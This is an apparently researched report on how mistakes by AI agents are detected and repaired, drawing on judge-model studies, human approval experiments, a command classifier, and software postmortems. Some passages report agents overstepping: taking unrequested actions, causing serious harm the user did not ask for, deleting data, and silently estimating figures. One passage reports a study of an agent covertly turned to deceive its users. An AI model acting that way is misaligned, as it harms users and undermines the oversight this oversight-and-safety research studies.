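Judges score higher at telling whether a run failed at all, mostly because of the measure used, though Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges are much better at this task. The paper uses F1, which combines the share of failed runs that a judge flags with the share of flagged runs that had failed. The best scores were 69.9% for software and 88.2% for terminal work, but a judge that called every run a failure would get about 68% and 86%, because at least half the runs in each set had failed. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of failed software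 runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged fewer runs but missed two thirds of the failures.

To help an agent recover, the judge would have to find the mistake while the run is still going. Zhao and colleagues tested this by showing Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and asking whether it was already past saving. When the model said yes, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of the cases that were past saving. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the agent stopped recovering. Giving the model the task's requirements, instead of just the task's name, raised the share of cases it caught from 18% to 29%, which makes sense because it's impossible to see that an agent has ignored a requirement without knowing what the requirement was.

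Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 of their labelled runs. Most steps in a run are right, so a judge can score well by approving everything. To prevent this, they based Scout's reward for finding mistakes in failed runs on its accuracy on right steps multiplied by its accuracy on wrong ones, so approving every step earned none of that reward. They report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the much larger models, and that it can also locate them in the biology tasks, which it never saw in training.

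Using Scout to choose the best of several attempts at the same task raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On SWE-bench, Scout raised the rate from 75.6% to 78.0%, but it reached 77.4% when Gemini 3 Flash chose, only three fewer tasks out of 500.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could also warn an agent during a run, but these tests used finished runs. Choosing among finished runs works in a sandbox, where the rejected attempts have no lasting effects. If an agent paid the suppliers in each of five attempts, choosing the best attempt afterwards would not reverse the payments made in the other four.

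## Experiments on whether people notice mistakes

Agents repair only some of their mistakes, and AI judges often can't find them, so the claim that mistakes are easy to recover from depends heavily on people noticing them. "Review" can mean three tasks: approving an action before the agent takes it, inspecting a finished product, or noticing later that something is wrong. In the bookkeeping example, the owner might approve Thursday's payments, read through the ledger on Friday, or wonder two months later why a supplier keeps asking for more money. The evidence on approval and inspection is much better than the evidence on noticing later.

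### Approving commands one at a time

The largest experiment on approval appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before running commands that could change something. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). A classifier, an AI model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

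Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. But the pattern fits *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped review under time pressure.

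The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 13.6% figure probably understates how well programmers protect their own work. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and a tester who recognised the danger could reasonably have thought a test environment contained nothing worth protecting. The vendor recorded what testers approved, which may differ from what they noticed. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual.

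Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published it to justify making the classifier the default. The classifier is built to stop clearly dangerous commands and does less well on ambiguous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The post warns against replacing careful human review with the classifier on high-stakes infrastructure.

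Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. An AI model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. These users did have something to lose, but they had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

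### Approvers who did better

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recorded much better results from people with no software background. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

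Participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach, but that figure may understate how closely they were paying attention. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68%.

These participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were overreach, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. Yan's other two groups suggest that removing harmless prompts isn't enough. In one, an AI model automatically approved eight of the required actions. Seven of the ten remaining prompts were overreach, but participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. In the other, participants set their own rules in advance for categories such as spending and deleting. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the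 overreach the system asked them about.

People may notice more mistakes if approval prompts explain a command's effects in plain language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

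A clear description also has limits. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, an agent's request to pay a supplier $10,800 doesn't look wrong on its own. To check it, the owner would have to remember that the invoice was for €10,000 and know the exchange rate.

### Plans and single commands

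According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one command in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. The comparison with plans is more informative, since the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and only 3% of single commands.

Plans come up for review less often than commands and are usually written in ordinary language. The user has to decide whether a plan is what they wanted, which most people find easier than judging whether a line of code is safe. So people probably review better when they make a few decisions about aims than when they make many about technical steps.

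However, the two rates don't prove this. A user may reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind, and bad plans may be more common than bad commands. Commands also come up far more often than plans. At these rates, someone who sees one plan and fifty commands in a session would reject an average of 0.39 plans and 1.5 commands.

People can also accept a plausible plan without thinking about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Some first had to answer short questions about the plan. Questions about its hidden assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, and didn't increase mental effort. Participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful, but these worked less well.

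Approving a plan catches only the mistakes that are visible in the plan. "Look up the exchange rate, convert the invoices, pay the suppliers, file the return" is a good plan for the bookkeeping week. The owner could notice that the last two steps are hard to undo and ask to see the ledger before the agent takes them. But the agent hasn't looked up the rate when the owner approves the plan, so if it uses the wrong one, somebody has to find the mistake in the finished work.

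### Inspecting finished work

Researchers were measuring how well people inspect finished work long before AI agents existed. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine experiments in which over 1,000 people searched spreadsheets for errors and found 60% of them on average. A single inspector reading program code finds 20% to 40% of the defects, which is why formal code inspection uses teams. Proofreaders catch 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones.

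Detection rates vary widely between errors, which the averages don't show. In one experiment with experienced spreadsheet developers, half of the 14 errors had detection rates below 40%, and three had rates below 10%. Nobody found all 14. Omissions are particularly hard to spot. In another experiment, experience made inspectors faster but didn't help them find more errors.

Additional reviewers help less than one might expect. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), sixty students searched a spreadsheet containing eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%, but no group found an error that none of its members had found alone. If each student had missed errors independently, three together would have found about 95% (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same errors.

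This matters for an owner who looks over the agent's ledger every evening. If the owner had an independent 40% chance of missing an error each evening, only 1% of errors would still be unnoticed after five evenings. But if the owner misses the same kinds of error every time, nearly 40% could go unnoticed.

In the earlier calculation from OpenAI's GDPval formula, trying GPT-5 saves money at a 10% miss rate as long as the average miss costs less than about $1,250. That limit falls to about $580 if the miss rate rises to 40%.

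### People reviewing AI work

Recent experiments with AI-written work give similar or lower rates. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a silent defect that broke a stated requirement. A billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

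Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to this task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Very few people skipped checking altogether. In 23 of the 43 failures, they ran only generic checks, such as repeating the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. To expose the billing defect, participants needed to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognise it.

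In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence, since people averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. The six self-described beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, also found overconfidence. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Eighty-six programmers judged whether AI-written assertions were correct. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in their judgments of both. Poor explanatory comments made them more confident than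 no comments did.

These rates would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 assertions are wrong. The programmers would flag about five of those ten, along with about 23 of the 90 correct ones, so only about one flag in six would mark a real error. A reviewer who learns that most of their suspicions are wrong may stop following them up.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied agent work in a web browser. In one task the agent had to calculate what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

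In a second study, twelve people judged whether an agent's answers were right, using three kinds of summary of its work. They spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text with citations, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. A third study tested an interface built around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

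Reviewers can also miss a mistake because they never open the file that contains it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of published papers. An AI reviewer had found a potentially fatal error in raw code, and one of the scientists remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened that code. An agent that works for a week can produce far more files than anyone will open.

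### When the machine is usually right

People tend to watch a system less closely once it has proved reliable, which psychologists call automation complacency. A related tendency, automation bias, is to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Dissanayake and colleagues recount that Lisanne Bainbridge described another concern in 1983, that automation erodes the expertise people need to step in when it fails.

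*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

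Professional knowledge also helps with decisions about teaching, but it doesn't prevent most errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with paid online participants on these decisions. When an AI label was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. If the same holds for coding, Anthropic's paid testers may have been somewhat less careful than professionals at work, but a gap of this size wouldn't explain a 13.6% detection rate.

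A reviewer who relies on the agent's own account of its work may do worse than one who doesn't see it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that when a model was wrong, showing raters its evidence, reasoning and judgements cut their odds of a correct answer by more than half compared with unassisted raters. Showing only its overall judgement had no statistically significant effect.

A visible failure can restore attention, perhaps only briefly. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task where the agent's code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is a hint at most.

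If complacency works this way, better agents may not leave fewer errors in the finished work. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2% of its documents and a reviewer catches 60% of those mistakes, so about 0.8% of documents still have an error after review. If the next version makes half as many mistakes, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of them, 0.8% of documents still have an error. The remaining errors may also take longer to find, because people trust the documents more.

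### Where review worked

The clearest success comes from medicine. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review probably works unusually well for speech recognition because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, and a clinician who was in the room can compare the note with what they remember. Missing statements are still hard to notice.

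Feedback may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of them recognised the defect, though they didn't check more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice, or from participants suspecting a trap. In ordinary work, few people learn which errors they missed.

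*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) provides some field evidence from a company that had told its programmers to double their output. If hurried reviewers were letting faulty AI-written code through, the programmers who submitted it should have had to fix more of it within two weeks. They did submit fixes more often after AI-written changes, but they also submitted more new features, by nearly the same margin. AI-written code therefore didn't seem to need disproportionate repair. This is reassuring about errors that surface within two weeks, but the method can't detect mistakes that nobody has found yet.

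Experiments may also overestimate the share of errors reviewers catch, because participants are asked to review everything. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used AI to draft documents said they verified 70% of the output on average. They may have concentrated on the risky parts, but if they had chosen at random and caught 60% of the errors in what they read, they would have caught 42% of all errors.

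### Noticing later

Hardly any experiments cover the third task, in which nobody has asked for a review and the person has moved on to something else. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people before their experiment, and several said they only realised they weren't checking properly when something went visibly wrong. One had found that an article cited by the AI didn't exist, but a wrong exchange rate might never become obvious in that way.

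*Are You Sure?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether people notice an agent's mistakes. Its 303 participants worked with an AI agent that an attacker had secretly turned against them, and only 2.7% correctly identified the deception. But the attacks were designed to fool people, so this rate probably doesn't apply to unintentional errors.

People may also be losing the knowledge they need to suspect a mistake. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested programmers on code they had just written, with or without an agent, and found that those who had used an agent understood their code less well. Someone who doesn't know how a program calculates a figure is less likely to question the figure if it looks odd a month later.

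No published experiment seems to have had people review several days of an agent's work. The recent studies of agents used single sessions, often of an hour or less, and in most of them participants saw the work as soon as it was done. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study said it was hard to go back if they didn't check immediately.

Researchers could plant silent errors in a week of real office work and record when, if ever, the owner noticed each one. This would measure detection delay directly and give a first estimate of the repair rate with people involved. For now, the best records of such delays come from real failures, where investigators later worked out when the mistake occurred and when somebody found it.

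## Postmortems of software failures before AI agents

After a serious failure, software companies often publish a postmortem, which describes what went wrong, when people noticed and how they repaired it. Many also show how much of the damage people could still undo when they noticed it. People and conventional programs made all the mistakes in this section, though AI agents have since deleted databases too.

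### Two deletions that people noticed quickly

At about 23:30 UTC on 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted most of its main database. A second server was supposed to hold a live copy, but the copy had fallen behind during a surge of traffic. The engineer meant to empty that server and copy everything across again, but ran the delete command on the main server instead. The engineer noticed and stopped it within a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone.

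Detection was almost immediate, but an older, unnoticed mistake prevented a full recovery. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes that mistake. A program was supposed to back up the database every day, but its version was too old for the database, so it stopped with an error each time. The system emailed a warning about each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they lacked the right authentication. When the engineers looked for the backups, they found the storage folder empty. GitLab had not turned on another type of backup for its database servers because staff assumed the others were enough. The postmortem doesn't say how long the daily backups had been failing.

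GitLab was lucky that an engineer had copied the database by hand at 17:20 that day for an unrelated test. Without it, the latest copy would have been almost 24 hours old. Copying the data back took about 18 hours because the test system used cheap, slow disks. GitLab lost the database changes made after 17:20, which it estimates affected at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The projects' code survived because GitLab stored it elsewhere.

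GitLab also moved its record numbers forward by 100,000 so that new records would not reuse numbers assigned during the lost hours. Presumably some links and emails in the "outside world", which a rollback can't change, still referred to those numbers.

Atlassian, which makes software for managing projects and sharing documents, had much better backups when it deleted 883 customer sites on 5 April 2022. It meant to remove an old app from the sites, but the team that requested the removal supplied the sites' identifiers instead of the app's. The deletion system accepted either kind without a warning. According to Atlassian (2022), the script ran from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC and affected 775 customers.

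The script had passed several checks, which gave good evidence that it worked, but the mistake was in the list of identifiers it used. Colleagues reviewed which function the script called but didn't check the identifiers. A trial in a test environment couldn't have exposed the problem, because the identifiers didn't exist there. A first live run on 30 sites went well because its identifiers dated from before the mix-up.

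A customer reported a problem at 07:46, eight minutes after the script started. Atlassian's monitoring had raised no alarm because the script was following a standard procedure. If the script deleted sites at a steady pace, it had removed about 300 by then, and stopping it immediately would have saved nearly two thirds of the sites it eventually deleted. Atlassian began its major-incident process at 08:17, after the script had finished.

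Atlassian could restore its data to any point in the previous 30 days, and no customer lost more than five minutes of work. But some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back. Atlassian knew how to restore a single site, but it had no automated way to restore hundreds of sites into systems that other customers were still using. Its first method had about 70 steps and would have taken three weeks to restore all the sites. A second method, which reused the old identifiers, had just over 30 steps. More than 450 support engineers helped check the results.

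The script had also deleted customers' contact details and the site addresses they needed to file a support request. Many customers therefore couldn't report the problem in the usual way, and Atlassian couldn't easily reach them. Somebody noticed the mistake in time and Atlassian could undo it, but the repair took a great deal of work, so it didn't meet all four conditions for a minor mistake.

### Two mistakes that did nothing at first

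UniSuper is an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. In early 2023, Google staff left one field blank in an internal tool while setting up the fund's private cloud, a group of computing systems reserved for one customer. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the tool then applied a default nobody knew about, a one-year term followed by automatic deletion. The private cloud worked normally until the term ended and the system deleted it. UniSuper received no warning, because Google sent warnings only before deletions that a customer had requested.

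The outage began on 3 May 2024, according to Capital Brief's *Google accidentally deletes UniSuper's cloud subscription*, and IT Brew's *Google Cloud accidentally deletes Australian customer's account* (2024) dates the full restoration to 15 May. In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said it had kept duplicate systems in two locations, but the deletion had removed both. Backups held by another provider helped it recover.

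A common and sensible lesson from this incident is that firms should use more than one cloud company. Google later reported that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, also survived and helped with the recovery. Not all of the backups needed to be outside Google, as long as they were outside the private cloud. Neither company has published how much data UniSuper lost, if any.

At the American stockbroker Knight Capital, an installation mistake took only a few days to have an effect. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new trading software on eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and nobody else checked the installation. That server still contained Power Peg, an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disabled that feature without anyone noticing.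 The new software reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, later reconstructed the events (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

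Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened but couldn't quickly identify the source. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight rolled back the new software on the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because the earlier version still contained the faulty Power Peg code, which those servers then began to run.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. Every trade was with another party, so Knight couldn't recover its money by restoring its own systems. Before 9:30 that morning, it could have prevented the loss by copying the new program to one more server.

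### A deletion that ran for 43 hours

A backup script deleted research data at Kyoto University in December 2021. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the university's supercomputer, maintained the script, which was also meant to delete log files more than ten days old. HPE renamed a variable to make the script easier to read, then installed the new version while the old one was still running. The computer loaded the new version partway through, when some variables had no value. It then deleted files from the main storage instead of old logs, according to a translation of HPE's letter in The Stack.

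The deletions lasted from 17:32 on 14 December to 12:43 on 16 December. Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) puts the loss at about 34 million files, or 77 terabytes. That averages about 13,000 files a minute. If the rate was steady, stopping the script after an hour would have limited the loss to about 2% of those files.

The notice doesn't say who discovered the problem or how. The script deleted only files unchanged since 3 December. Researchers were less likely to be working on these files, which may help explain the delay. Fourteen research groups lost files, and the university couldn't restore four of the groups' files from backup.

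| Incident | Mistake | When people noticed | What closed the recovery window | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, 2017 | Engineer emptied the wrong server at 23:30 | Within seconds, but they hadn't noticed that the daily backups were failing | The deletion, for changes since the last usable copy | Database restored to 17:20, about six hours of changes lost |
| Atlassian, 2022 | Team supplied the wrong identifiers, on an unknown date before 5 April | First customer report 8 minutes into the deletion | Stayed open, with 30 days of backups | All sites restored within 14 days, at most five minutes of data lost |
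| UniSuper, 2024 | Google staff left a field blank in early 2023 | About a year later, when the system deleted the private cloud | The end of the one-year term ended the chance of an easy fix, but backups survived | Services restored by 15 May, no published figure for lost data |
| Kyoto University, 2021 | HPE replaced a script while it was running | Up to 43 hours after the deletions began | Each deletion, for files without a backup | No backup for four of 14 groups |
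| Knight Capital, 2012 | Technician missed one of eight servers, from 27 July | 1 August, as the market opened | Each completed trade | More than $460 million lost |

### Damage that takes weeks or months to find

All five of these incidents eventually caused damage that was hard to overlook. *Data Integrity*, a chapter in Google's book on running large computer systems, has some evidence on less obvious damage, drawn from a study of 19 data recovery efforts at the company. The most common losses visible to users came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. The hardest cases involved small amounts of corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went into use. The chapter doesn't include a count of these cases.

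When engineers discover an error this late, they can avoid discarding good work by extracting the affected records from older copies and merging them with the current data. They may have to take different records from copies made on different days.

One of Google's examples took a month to be discovered. On 6 February 2012, Google Music first ran a redesigned program for deleting music that users no longer wanted. On 6 March, a user reported that some songs were being skipped. The engineer who investigated initially suspected a playback problem, then found that the new program had deleted the link to the audio. The program had wrongly removed about 600,000 tracks belonging to 21,000 users.

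Google found 436,223 of the tracks on backup tapes. Restoring them took about a week and required more than 5,000 tapes, which trucks brought from storage sites. The program had deleted the other 161,000 or so before Google could back them up, so Google, like GitLab, relied on some copies that were not backups. Most of these tracks were purchased or promotional songs, which Google could replace from its own store. For the rest, it prompted the music software on users' computers to upload the files again, and it doesn't say whether every file came back.

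Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, studied silent failures in nine widely used systems that run on many computers, including databases and file systems. In these failures, the software violated a guarantee to its users but kept running without a crash or an error message. In one case, a file system was supposed to spread copies of data across racks of computers, so that losing one rack wouldn't destroy them all, but it put every copy of some data on the same rack. Users could still read their files, but they had lost protection without knowing it, as GitLab had with its backups.

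On average, 39% of the sampled failures in each system were silent, ranging from 20% to 57% across systems. Developers rated 24% of silent failures "critical", compared with 8% of all sampled failures. These figures come from bug reports, which count a bug once however many people it affects, so they don't measure the share of all errors that are silent.

More testing before release might not have caught many of these failures. In 73% of the 109 cases that Lou and colleagues studied closely, the developers already had a test for the guarantee that the software violated, but the test didn't recreate the conditions that caused the failure. In 40%, the software met the guarantee at first and violated it later, so a check immediately after the action would have passed.

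In the 34 cases where users clearly explained how they had discovered the problem, all of them had noticed it indirectly, usually through something odd in a log, a file or the performance of another task. Lou and colleagues warn that these reports overstate how well users find silent failures, since users don't report failures they haven't noticed.

Automatic checks can make some of these failures visible. Lou and colleagues built a tool that learns rules from the tests developers write after fixing a bug, then checks those rules while the system runs. It caught six of seven later failures and reduced the systems' throughput by an average of 1.27%. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach that caught 15 of 20 failures. Google says Gmail's daily checks reveal, within 24 hours, bugs that make its data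 inconsistent. In the bookkeeping example, a nightly comparison of the ledger's exchange rate with a published one would have found the mistake on Monday night, but someone would have had to think of that check beforehand.

### What made recovery possible

A spare copy helped only if the mistake couldn't reach it. GitLab's second server and UniSuper's second location could protect against equipment failure, but neither survived human error. Google's chapter warns against treating such duplicates as backups, because synchronisation will repeat a mistaken deletion on every copy, probably before anyone can stop it.

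Delaying deletion can also leave time to recover data. In "soft deletion", the system hides data immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period. Atlassian's script had deleted sites without a waiting period, and the first change the company promised was universal soft deletion. In a later update, Atlassian (2022) announced a delay for site deletions and said it had reduced the number of services that could carry out deletions.

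Google says soft deletion usually keeps data for 15 to 60 days before destroying it, and that people report or detect most hijacked accounts and data problems within 60 days. A 60-day delay would have been long enough to catch the Google Music mistake, which was discovered after 29 days, but not problems that take several months to appear. Google also can't keep deleted data forever, because it promises users that it will destroy the data within a reasonable time, and it had built the faulty Google Music program to keep that promise. Soft deletion also doesn't help when a program overwrites a correct number with a wrong one, unless the system keeps the old version.

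Backups are also more reliable if people practise restoring them. At GitLab, nobody was responsible for testing the backups, so the first real test came after the database was gone. Google had simulated large Gmail restores many times before it lost a significant amount of users' email in February 2011, so it could estimate how long the repair would take. It recovered more than 99% of the data within that time. Google also had far more staff and money than GitLab, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

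None of this would have saved Knight, which needed a control that stopped the trades before they happened. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit either, so whoever was watching had to know it already. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on test data, but it fixed only the system involved and didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

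### Quiet recoveries

We can't use published incidents to estimate how often people recover from mistakes. Suppose a company makes 1,000 mistakes a year, quietly fixes 999 of them and publishes a postmortem about the other one. Someone who read only postmortems would think the company's mistakes usually ended in disaster.

Quiet recoveries appear to be common. Atlassian says it regularly restores data that customers have deleted by accident. Google describes a problem in 2013 that could have made files disappear from Google Drive. An automatic check found and repaired the inconsistencies, so the engineers could wait until Monday to fix the cause. We know about this only because Google used it as an example in its book.

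Some bad outcomes are missing too. A company may not publish a postmortem of a loss that few customers know about, and nobody can write one about an undiscovered mistake. We therefore can't use these incidents to estimate the repair rate in the model above, or even say whether an estimate would be too high or too low.

The accounts also come from people with something at stake. Google calls the UniSuper deletion an isolated incident, and Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying most of its findings. Hindsight can make a warning look clearer than it was. The SEC doesn't say how many other automatic messages Knight's staff received that morning, so the 97 emails may have been a less obvious chance to prevent the loss than they now seem.

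### Do older mistakes cost more to fix?

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) avoided much of this selection problem by using routine records from 171 software projects. The developers had logged the defects they found, including minor ones, and the time they spent on their work. The paper used these records to test a common belief in software engineering, that a defect takes much more effort to fix the longer it remains in a project.

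The belief that software errors cost much more to fix later has weak support. Menzies and colleagues traced nearly every citation they found for it to a 1981 book and related work by the same author. The book's best-known chart, based on large projects from the 1970s, showed the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold before the software was delivered. In 171 newer projects from 2006 to 2014, they found no consistent or substantial increase. They suggest that the effect may have been real when programmers used punch cards, and that modern tools have made late changes much easier.

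The paper's definition of the effect was demanding, because a fix had to be harder in a later phase than in all the earlier phases combined. If fixes took an hour in each of the first three phases, a fix in the fourth had to take more than three hours to count. But the paper also reports that, in the overwhelming majority of its results, delay caused no statistically significant increase in the time needed for a fix.

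The projects were mostly small, with a median length of about two months, and all used a method that includes frequent reviews. Two of the paper's four authors worked for the institute that developed it. They argue that the method mainly improves record-keeping and couldn't have eliminated such a large effect. That may be right, but frequent reviews may also keep defects from spreading.

The study's most important limit is that it covers only defects that developers fixed before delivery, when no customer yet relied on the software. The paper mentions workshop participants from IBM and Toshiba who said that fixes after delivery cost more than 100 times as much as early ones in large projects but didn't provide the underlying data.

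Within that limit, the study is good evidence that mistakes take little effort to fix. It also counts against the earlier example in which one faulty document led to 256 within eight weeks. Work that depends on a mistake can in principle build up that quickly, but this doesn't seem to have happened much in these projects.

The result is also compatible with the postmortems. The mistakes at UniSuper and Knight had no effect at first. Repairing them probably stayed about equally hard until the term ended at UniSuper and the market opened at Knight, then suddenly became harder. At Kyoto University and Google Music, the damage grew over time because a program kept deleting files. The age of a mistake therefore seems to matter less than whether it is still causing damage and what is due to happen next.

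## Deployed agents: usage figures and reported incidents

People and ordinary programs caused the failures in the postmortems. The main evidence on AI agents in real use is public incident reports and usage figures from AI companies. The two give quite different impressions.

### A million tool calls

The usage figures are mostly reassuring. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message. Claude read each call in context and classified 0.8% as irreversible, 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having a human involved in some way.

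If every call had the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 1,000 calls would contain eight irreversible actions on average, and only about one such run in 3,000 would contain none. Real runs almost certainly vary much more than this, because the average covers very different kinds of work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study, lists back-office automation next at 9.1%, with finance and accounting at 4.0%. A coding agent mostly reads and edits files, which programmers can usually restore. If 0.1% of coding calls and 1.5% of all others were irreversible, the overall average would still be 0.8%, but a run of 1,000 coding calls would contain one irreversible action on average, while a run of 1,000 other calls would contain fifteen.

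The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A coding agent that edits files 500 times counts a hundred times as much as an agent that takes five calls to look up a customer, write a reply and send it, even though one of those five calls, sending the email, can't be undone.

Irreversible actions probably come late in many runs. The agent that reorders parts commits no money until it has quotes and an approval, and the bookkeeping agent sends nothing before Wednesday. This leaves more time to catch a mistake than if irreversible actions were spread evenly through the run. But a late irreversible action can make several days of unnoticed mistakes permanent at once, so one careful check just before it would help more than eight checks at random points.

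Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and most such emails contain no mistake. Because Claude judged calls one at a time, the figure also misses mistakes that become permanent later, such as the wrong exchange rate. A single call also doesn't always show whether a backup exists, which often determines whether somebody can undo a deletion.

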